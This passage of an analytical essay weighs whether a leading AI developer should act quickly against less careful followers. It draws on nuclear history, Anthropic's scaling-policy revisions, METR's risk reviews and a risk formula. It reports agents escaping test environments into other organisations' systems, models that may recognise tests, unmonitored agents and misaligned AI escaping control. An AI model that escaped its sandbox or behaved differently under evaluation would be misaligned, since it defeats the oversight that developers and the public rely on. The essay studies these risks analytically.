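Later nuclear states have had fewer known accidents. A British and a French submarine, both built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

This comparison favors the later states because they have had far fewer weapons. Between 1950 and 1980 the American stockpile averaged about 19,000 warheads, so there was roughly one accident for every 19,000 warheads kept for a year. India and Pakistan have each built up to about 170 or 180 warheads since 1998, which makes perhaps 5,000 warhead-years between them. At the American rate, we would expect about a quarter of an accident, and the chance of having none would be around 77%. That chance would be 45% at three times the American rate and 7% at ten times. The two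 countries' record is therefore evidence against extreme carelessness but almost no evidence for or against a moderate difference, and either country might have hidden an accident.

The figures support Waltz on one point. A follower that wants only a deterrent can take fewer risks than a leader that wants superiority. For decades China, India and Pakistan kept most of their warheads apart from their missiles, while the United States had thousands ready to use at short notice.

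Pakistan's worst known nuclear failure was in security. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who had led its uranium enrichment work, sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. But the United States, the first nuclear state, had also failed to protect its secrets. Spies took a bomb design from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union copied it for its own first bomb.

### When the United States feared a Chinese bomb

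American leaders considered something close to the urgency argument in the early 1960s, when they expected a nuclear-armed China to be more dangerous than the Soviet Union. Mao Zedong had said in 1957 that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how the Kennedy administration looked into destroying China's nuclear plants and sounded out Moscow about helping. A State Department study argued against an attack, partly on the grounds that the bomb would change Chinese behaviour very little. President Johnson decided not to strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

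China then promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept only a few hundred warheads. It was not always careful. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead hundreds of miles across its own territory, and in 1969 its troops attacked Soviet soldiers on the border, which led Moscow to consider a nuclear strike. But the Soviet Union had also flown a live warhead overland, in 1956. The forecast that Mao would behave far worse with the bomb than earlier nuclear powers was wrong, and acting on it might have started a war.

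The United States, as the leader in nuclear weapons, also found that it could make followers safer. In 1962 American officials publicly described the electronic locks they were putting on their weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal but withheld its own locks for fear of revealing too much about American designs, the New York Times reported in 2007. A leader in AI must likewise decide which safety methods it can share without helping a rival catch up.

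### Where the comparison fails

The history of nuclear weapons is a reason not to assume that a state will be reckless because it developed a technology later than others. But it is a poor guide to how often things would go wrong with AI.

Waltz's argument applies to a government that might use AI as a weapon, but not to one that might lose control of it. A nuclear weapon does not act on its own, so a careful government can lock it away, and an accident with one bomb might destroy a city but would not spread. A misaligned superintelligence could cause a disaster by itself, and fear of retaliation would not deter it. Having only a few such systems would not help either, because one could be enough to cause the disaster.

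After Hiroshima, everyone also knew what nuclear weapons did, but governments disagree about whether AI could escape control. Even a government that wants to be careful may guard against the wrong danger, as Chen's list suggests. Sagan's worries about secrecy and bad organisation apply better to AI, since they don't depend on rulers wanting to take risks.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. If stolen or published model weights let many more states have powerful AI, the conduct of the least careful government among them would matter more than China's. Sagan's warnings about poverty, coups and lack of expertise apply much more to some of those governments than to China.

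## How careful the leading companies have been

The urgency argument depends on the leader being careful as well as ahead. Anthropic is the best test of this because it led for much of 2026, has the highest safety grades and wrote down in 2023 what it promised to do if its precautions fell short. In February 2026 it withdrew the most important part of that promise, mainly because it feared other developers would be less careful.

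### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, known as AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

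Anthropic allowed itself one exception because of competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recall that Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case in which a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. That is close to the urgency argument, but Anthropic presented the case as a remote possibility. A year later it widened the exception to cover much more ordinary competitors.

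The table lists the changes that matter most here, mainly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if its safeguards fell short, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
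| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause, and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Added that it might pause even where the policy did not require it |
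| 3.4 | July 2026 | Ruled that AI which only offsets a slowdown in progress does not meet the threshold for automated research |

Anthropic made two of these changes shortly before the requirements would have applied. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next safety level, and in May it excluded insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to cover. It activated ASL-3 that same month. Anthropic's argument for excluding insiders was that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and the few employees able to steal the model hardly added to it. But when a company changes a rule just as it takes effect, the change looks the same to outsiders whether the argument for it is good or bad.

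Anthropic gave several reasons for version 3.0. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but the passes did not prove it was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that better models were out before the results came in. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

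Anthropic, the leader in this case, weakened its promise mainly because it thought followers might be careless. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

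### What Anthropic promises about competitors

Version 3.4 has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The most important ones apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it sees or expects progress at double the earlier rate and AI's contribution is probably the reason. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would make it 81-fold.

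What Anthropic promises to do with such a model depends on who is behind it:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
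| A competitor is close and has not contained the risk | No promise to delay |

The appendix does not state the last row, but the row follows from what the appendix leaves out. It describes the situation in which the urgency argument recommends moving fast. Anthropic also does not promise to delay if it can't tell which situation it is in, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell. But it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

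The first promise can also expire before the safety work is finished. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs eight months to build a strong argument that its model is safe. After it delays for four months, the follower is only two months behind. If Anthropic decides that two months is not a significant lead, it may go ahead with half of the safety work still to do. In 2017 Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to have a lead long enough for its safety work, whereas this appendix commits Anthropic to delay for that work only while its lead is significant.

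*Racing to the Precipice* predicted the same behaviour in 2013. In its model, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead and falls the more rivals dislike each other's success. In its policy, Anthropic plans to behave partly as the model predicts, although it presents the policy as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

The leader's care therefore depends partly on what it believes about the followers, so we can't treat it as fixed when comparing it with theirs. If two companies had policies like this one and each thought the other was careless, neither would have promised to wait, even if both would wait for a rival they trusted. A follower could also make Anthropic more careful by publishing strong evidence of its own precautions. Since Anthropic decides for itself whether a lead is significant, it can release itself from a costly delay by concluding that a rival is close.

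The first two promises may already matter. On 10 November Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the company's statement a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model, while the one to the regulator was about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic said it was still working out what the determination implied.

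Anthropic also warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. A week later it added that it had already failed to identify one in time. A promise to delay at a threshold is less useful if the company learns only afterwards that it has passed the threshold.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it did. He accepts that the policy always said Anthropic could revise it. But employees had presented it as binding, and people relied on it when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. After a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, one of its senior safety researchers, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Anthropic dropped one of the commitments he cited,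 the promise to define the next level's tests, in version 2.1.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, partly agrees with the critics. He writes that the policy's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more binding than they were, and that this reflected poor judgement, including his own. He still thinks the new policy is better than the old one.

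Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic retreat openly than do so silently just before a release, but he concludes that it now offers "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also points out that the change is larger than it looks. Version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold or was about to, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. The new version lets Anthropic lower them even if it is the first to cross.

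Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replies that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose good binding promises, and that a company should not be stuck with bad ones. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They first reacted negatively, because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive after considering the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used its exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot, and a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

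Williams and Freund think two new requirements make up for some of the loss. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that covers some models it uses only internally. If it decides to go ahead partly because other companies' AI is already dangerous, it has to say so, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were lax, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are strict or far behind.

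In both assessments, Anthropic was unlikely to keep the original promise if that required a great sacrifice. Williams and Freund had already doubted that it would pause, and Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had the faintest confidence in the policy. If they were right, the 2023 promise was weak evidence of care, and we can infer less from its loss about how Anthropic will behave than the headlines suggested. Its loss is still a reason to give little weight to promises in general. An actual pause would be better evidence, and Mowshowitz says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and makes a significant sacrifice to do so.

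### The other companies' exceptions

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also made exceptions in case competitors were careless, mostly before Anthropic's change in 2026. The table shows what they wrote in their 2025 safety frameworks, with Anthropic's earlier exception for comparison.

| Company | Date | If this happens elsewhere | The company may do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | A rival reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
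| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Decline to adopt some of the measures itself |
| Meta | February 2025 | Another model or tool already makes the same harm possible | Treat its own model as below the threshold, because it does not "uniquely enable" the harm |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, if it says so publicly, adds little to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |

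OpenAI's exception is the most restrictive of the four, because OpenAI has to confirm what the rival has done and remain more careful than it. But the second condition is easy to meet if the rival is careless. If a rival's safeguards stop half of all attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 60% and still be more protective.

All four exceptions rest on the idea that a company's model does little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made that argument for version 3.0, describing a scenario in which others go ahead and Anthropic is not "contributing any additional risk". The argument is often right about misuse, because a criminal who can download GLM-5.3 gains little from a second model with weak safeguards.

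A rival's carelessness may excuse a company for having weaker filters against hackers, but not for having weaker checks on whether its own AI is misaligned, because a second system that escapes control is a new danger whatever the first one does. If a careless developer runs a 10% chance of losing control of its AI and another developer lowers its standards to the same level, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 19%. If the second developer keeps its risk down to 2%, the chance is about 12%.

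Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that all four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own. They called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined all the safety frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that prominent panel members share the institute's worries about catastrophic risk. That may have affected the grades, but the companies' own documents show the exceptions.

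In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. No company offered to stop first, and according to the institute, each statement was conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms everyone could verify.

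### What METR found at Anthropic

Companies can easily make and change promises, so their conduct is better evidence of how careful they are. Anthropic's conduct is the best documented, thanks to its risk reports and to METR, the organisation that investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models up to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Such filters are part of ASL-3, a set of safeguards that Anthropic counts among its policy's successes.

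Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that they are very unlikely to have undetected severe misalignment, and that if such misalignment existed throughout a model, Anthropic's defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

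*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

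Jurkovic and his colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. If Anthropic's influence had any effect, it probably made the review milder.

If limited capability kept the risk from Anthropic's models low in July 2026, a follower whose models are no more capable than those would also run a fairly low risk of an AI catastrophe, even if it took far fewer precautions. A difference in care would start to matter at higher levels of capability, where METR's reviewers were not confident that the leader would recognise the danger.

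METR also examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was low. METR had much more access for the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic had reported that progress was less than twice as fast as before. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

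METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't settle how careful the company has been. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This worry is reasonable, and anyone who thinks followers are less careful should share it. But when a leader withholds information to protect its lead, others are less able to check how careful it is.

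### Security lapses, inquiries and resignations

A leader that worries about careless followers has an extra reason to keep its most dangerous models away from them. But in 2026 unauthorised people got access to Mythos, which Anthropic had limited to trusted defenders. Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI also got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes Anthropic's cases partly to a failure of operational security.

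By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside European law. An investigation is not a finding of guilt, but the companies themselves had disclosed the events that prompted these.

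Some insiders also left in protest. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's alignment work, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. He and Coxon seem to disagree more about whether to stay at Anthropic than about the danger.

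David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The same month, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

The criticism continued when Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that a public statement the day before had drawn attention to the risks the company was taking. Their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement, which more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed by 24 November.

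This evidence counts against the leaders, but it can't show that they are less careful than their followers. A developer that publishes nothing and gives outsiders no access will have fewer known failures, however careless it is. METR could criticise Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic wrote one. Likewise, safety staff can resign in protest only if a company has some, and the index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

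### Delays, outside testing and admissions

The leaders have also made some sacrifices. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, as described earlier. On 30 November, eleven days after the share sale, when a company has new investors to please, it postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

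A six-week delay is probably too short to pass Mowshowitz's test. The delay also hurt Anthropic less than it might have, because the company had released Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier. Postponing a release does more to prevent misuse than to prevent an AI takeover. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, sabotage by misaligned AI is most likely inside AI companies, where models help train their successors. Models can do that work before they are released to customers.

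Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. He wants laws to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

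Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that it will give up business for a principle. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company lost a contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the dispute was not about losing control of AI, and the institute's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's other military work.

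The leading companies have also let outsiders examine them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside the companies could start operating outside the companies' control. In the autumn, before any law required it, Anthropic went further and began working with evaluators whose access is similar to that of employees.

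Anthropic has also met at least one of its non-binding goals. It aimed to have, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, after comparing its method with the outsiders' efforts. Williams and Freund had worried that Anthropic would assess its own performance, and it did so here, though against a test it had set in advance.

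Anthropic's admissions are perhaps the best evidence in its favour. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing alarming lapses that it did not have to reveal. Among other things, it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and it had let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and without restrictions. These disclosures are evidence of honesty, because a company that cared only about appearances would have kept quiet. But they are also evidence of carelessness, because they show that the developer with the best safety grade makes basic mistakes.

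### More careful than rivals, and careful enough

Whether the leader's caution is overstated depends on what we compare it with. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe alignment mainly requires competent people who care about it, but that every company looks bad to those who believe the problem is much harder.

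Anthropic mostly lives up to its reputation for care when compared with its rivals. It discloses more than they do, and no company with a weak grade is known to have given an outside evaluator as much access. Anthropic has weakened its pledges, but this narrows the gap less than it seems to, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened theirs too, and four of the five lowest-graded companies had never published a framework.

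The leader does much worse when judged against the danger than against its rivals. METR could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would catch a serious problem, Anthropic says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that automates research, and its promise to wait lapses when a rival gets close. If the leader is to act early with a system it has not fully verified, these failings matter most. Being more careful than xAI or DeepSeek does not enable it to determine whether that system is aligned.

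## How much less careful followers would have to be

Even if followers would be less careful than the leader, hurrying could still make a catastrophe more likely, because the leader's own act might cause one or fail to stop anyone. A simple formula gives how much less careful followers would have to be for hurrying to reduce the risk.

### When acting is safer than waiting

Let a be the chance that the leader's hurried act causes a catastrophe, and let s be the chance that the act stops the followers if it doesn't cause one. Let b be the chance that the followers cause a catastrophe if nobody stops them.

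If the leader waits, the risk is b. If it acts, the risk is at least a. Even if the act does no such harm, it fails to stop the followers with probability 1 − s, and they may then cause the catastrophe themselves. The total risk of acting is therefore

a + (1 − a)(1 − s)b

Acting is safer if this is less than b. Collecting the terms that contain a gives a(1 − b + bs) < bs, so the leader should act only if

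a < bs / (1 − b + bs)

The table shows the highest value of a at which acting is no worse than waiting.

| Risk from followers (b) | Act has a 10% chance of stopping them | 50% chance | Certain to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% | 90% |
| 99% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

Suppose b and s are both 50%, so that a has to be below one third. A leader with a 40% chance of causing the catastrophe is safer than its followers, but acting would raise the total risk from 50% to 55%. The premise of the urgency argument is then true, but its conclusion is false. Being safer than the followers is enough only if the leader's act is certain to work. If a and b are both 95%, even an act that is certain to work would not reduce the total risk. People who think no developer is careful enough see the choice in roughly this way.

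Solving the same inequality for b shows how dangerous the followers have to be:

b > a / (a + s(1 − a))

Suppose the leader would run a 5% risk if it took its time and a 10% risk if it hurried. If the act has a 50% chance of stopping the followers, b has to be above 18%, more than three and a half times the unhurried leader's risk. If the act has only a 10% chance of stopping them, b has to be above 53%, more than ten times the unhurried leader's risk.

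In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky was willing to accept almost a 50% chance of killing a billion people. This fits the formula because he thought b was close to 100%. If a is 50%, b has to be above 67% when the act has an even chance of working, and above 91% when it has a 10% chance. He also thought a was unlikely to fall in the middle of the range. *AGI Ruin* argues that a developer that could make its system less than certain to kill everyone could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. If so, the exact threshold would seldom matter.

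The value of s deserves as much attention as the other two. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai objects that destroying every GPU would not work, because everyone would start building new ones the next day. Yudkowsky uses that act only to illustrate the power required, but the objection applies to any act that delays followers without stopping them. The formula also leaves out the damage an act would do even if it went to plan, which would be enormous if the act were destroying every GPU.

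### Many followers who are as careful as the leader

The urgency argument can hold even if no follower is less careful than the leader. Suppose there are seven followers, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all seven avoid it is 0.9^7, or 48%, so the chance that at least one causes it, b, is about 52%. If the leader's act has an even chance of stopping them, acting is safer as long as the leader's own risk, a, is below 35%. Acting would therefore still be safer if haste tripled the leader's risk from 10% to 30%.

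The followers could even be more careful than the leader. In the earlier example, b had to be above 18%. Seven followers would together reach that figure if each ran an independent risk of slightly under 3%, which is less than the 5% risk the leader would run without hurrying.

These totals depend on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that all seven followers use the same alignment method, and that there is a 10% chance it has a flaw nobody has noticed. If it has the flaw, all their systems fail; otherwise none do. Then b is only 10%, the same as for a single follower.

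If the leader uses that method too, acting cannot help. The formula assumes that the followers' risk is the same even when the leader's act turns out to be safe. But with a shared flaw, the leader's act would go wrong in exactly the cases where the followers' systems would have, and in all other cases nobody would need to be stopped. Acting would carry at least a 10% risk however well it stopped others, and haste could only increase that risk.

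If present methods fail to align a superintelligence, it is better to assume that the cause is shared across developers, because they train their models in similar ways and sometimes on one another's outputs. *AGI Ruin* predicts that many alignment problems will appear only once a system is dangerously capable, and these would affect any developer that relied on the same methods.

But developers also make mistakes of their own, such as leaving agents unmonitored. *AM-Bench* showed that similar methods can also produce quite different models. And a follower has risks that the leader does not share if it copies the leader's capabilities without its remedies, or builds a new kind of system.

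The total risk from seven followers is therefore probably between 10% and 52%. If half of each follower's 10% risk came from a flaw they all shared and the rest from its own mistakes, the total would be about 35%.

### What the leader gains by waiting

The formula treats a as fixed, but a leader that waits can use the time to make its system safer. Suppose a starts at 40% and safety work reduces it by a tenth every month. The nearest follower is nine months behind, and b and s are both 50%.

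At first the leader shouldn't act, because 40% is above the threshold of one third. After two months, a has fallen to 32%, just below the threshold. Acting then would reduce the total risk from 50% to 49%. If the leader worked on safety for another six months, a would be 17% and the total risk of acting would be 38%. The extra delay adds no risk from followers, because none of them can cause the catastrophe yet. Once a leader's risk falls below the threshold, acting is better than never acting, but acting later may be much better still.

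Even if a follower caught up, the leader would not have to act that day. In this example, another month of safety work would be worthwhile if the followers had less than about a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe during that month.

A leader can also wait too long, because one follower may be easier to stop than five. If s fell from 50% to 10% over the eight months, acting at the end would carry a 54% risk, which is higher than the risk of not acting. So a long delay is worthwhile only if a falls quickly enough to offset the leader's declining chance of success.

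Waiting may be most valuable just after developers build AGI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months, when researchers can study the real system instead of weaker ones. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year and then slow down. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

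In Bostrom's model, the main harm from waiting is that people go on dying of disease and old age when a superintelligence might have saved them. This reason for haste would remain even if every follower were careful, but it usually still allows time for a pause. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and someone who also counted future generations would usually accept a longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction.

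### How the leader can change its followers' risk

The leader's conduct also affects b. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. A leader that hurries can make its followers hurry too, as race models predict for close competitors.

A failed attempt to stop followers could have a much stronger effect. Suppose b is 50%, but followers who survive the attempt become frightened and careless, which raises their risk to 70%. If the attempt has an even chance of success, a has to be below 23% instead of 33%. If it has only a 20% chance of success, acting is worse than waiting even when a is zero, because an 80% chance of failure followed by a 70% risk gives a total risk of 56%, compared with 50% for waiting. Followers who only expect an attempt also have a reason to rush.

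The leader can instead lower b by sharing safety methods. If this reduced the followers' risk from 50% to 30%, an act with an even chance of stopping them would be worthwhile only if a was below 18%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that sharing can backfire when it persuades a cautious follower to deploy. However, sharing doesn't require the leader to trust an unverified system.

Companies have found this kind of help hard to arrange. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. In September 2026, however, an OpenAI executive said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to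 Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

Competition law may discourage agreements to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating their pace would require an exemption from antitrust law, while Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

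A follower can also help the leader. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

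If OpenAI kept this promise as a follower, there would be one fewer developer able to cause a catastrophe and the leader would have less reason to hurry, so both a and b would fall. But the charter lets OpenAI judge whether a rival is safety-conscious, and people who founded a company because they distrusted the leader are unlikely to decide that the leader is safety-conscious. OpenAI kept competing after Anthropic took the lead in 2026.

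*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company's position is not entirely clear. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers until they have solved serious safety problems well enough to proceed. This commitment is vaguer, but rivals could act on it without first agreeing on which of them deserves to win.

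### Whether a careful team would ever act

Dai objected that, under MIRI's old plan, a team careful enough to trust would never feel sure enough of its system to launch it. Dai compares this to cryptography, where experts have published proofs that a system was secure and others have found years later that the proof depended on a false assumption, for example about what an attacker could do. Those systems were much simpler than an AI, and anyone could examine them. Dai would worry less about an AI design that thousands of leading researchers had examined for years, but a team in a hurry cannot wait for that.

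Dai had raised the same problem in 2013, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, had suggested that a small team could set very high standards of proof and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. Dai asked how a team could meet such standards when its design would depend on unsettled philosophical questions. Yudkowsky answered that the solutions should be short and simple once people stopped being confused. Dai feared that Yudkowsky would mistakenly believe he had found the right solutions.

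One commenter on Dai's later essay replies that a team can try to solve alignment and not build the system if the team fails. Habryka thinks MIRI behaved much like this when it gave up on its confidential research. Dai considers that lucky, and thinks MIRI might well have gone ahead and destroyed the world if its ideas had almost worked.

A better reply is that a careful team can act if it believes acting is safer than waiting, even if it doesn't believe its system is safe. If b is 90% and s is 50%, acting is better for any a below 82%. With those values, a team that gave its own system a 50% chance of killing everyone could be right to launch it even if the true chance was 75%.

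This reply works only if b is very high. If b is 20%, a has to be below 11%. If a team estimated its own risk at 5% but a hidden flaw had raised the true figure to 15%, it would make things worse by acting. Tests may not reveal such an error. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 10% risk fails each test 10% of the time, and one with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. The safer system would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time and the riskier one 33%, so five passes would be weak evidence that the risk was 10% rather than 20%.

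The objection is therefore strongest against a team that faces a moderate danger from followers. A team can answer it only with strong evidence that followers would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

### The leader's bias about itself and others

The leader has to estimate both a and b, and it is likely to make mistakes that favour acting. Dai points out that people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil and reckless. That tendency lowers the leader's estimate of a and raises its estimate of b.

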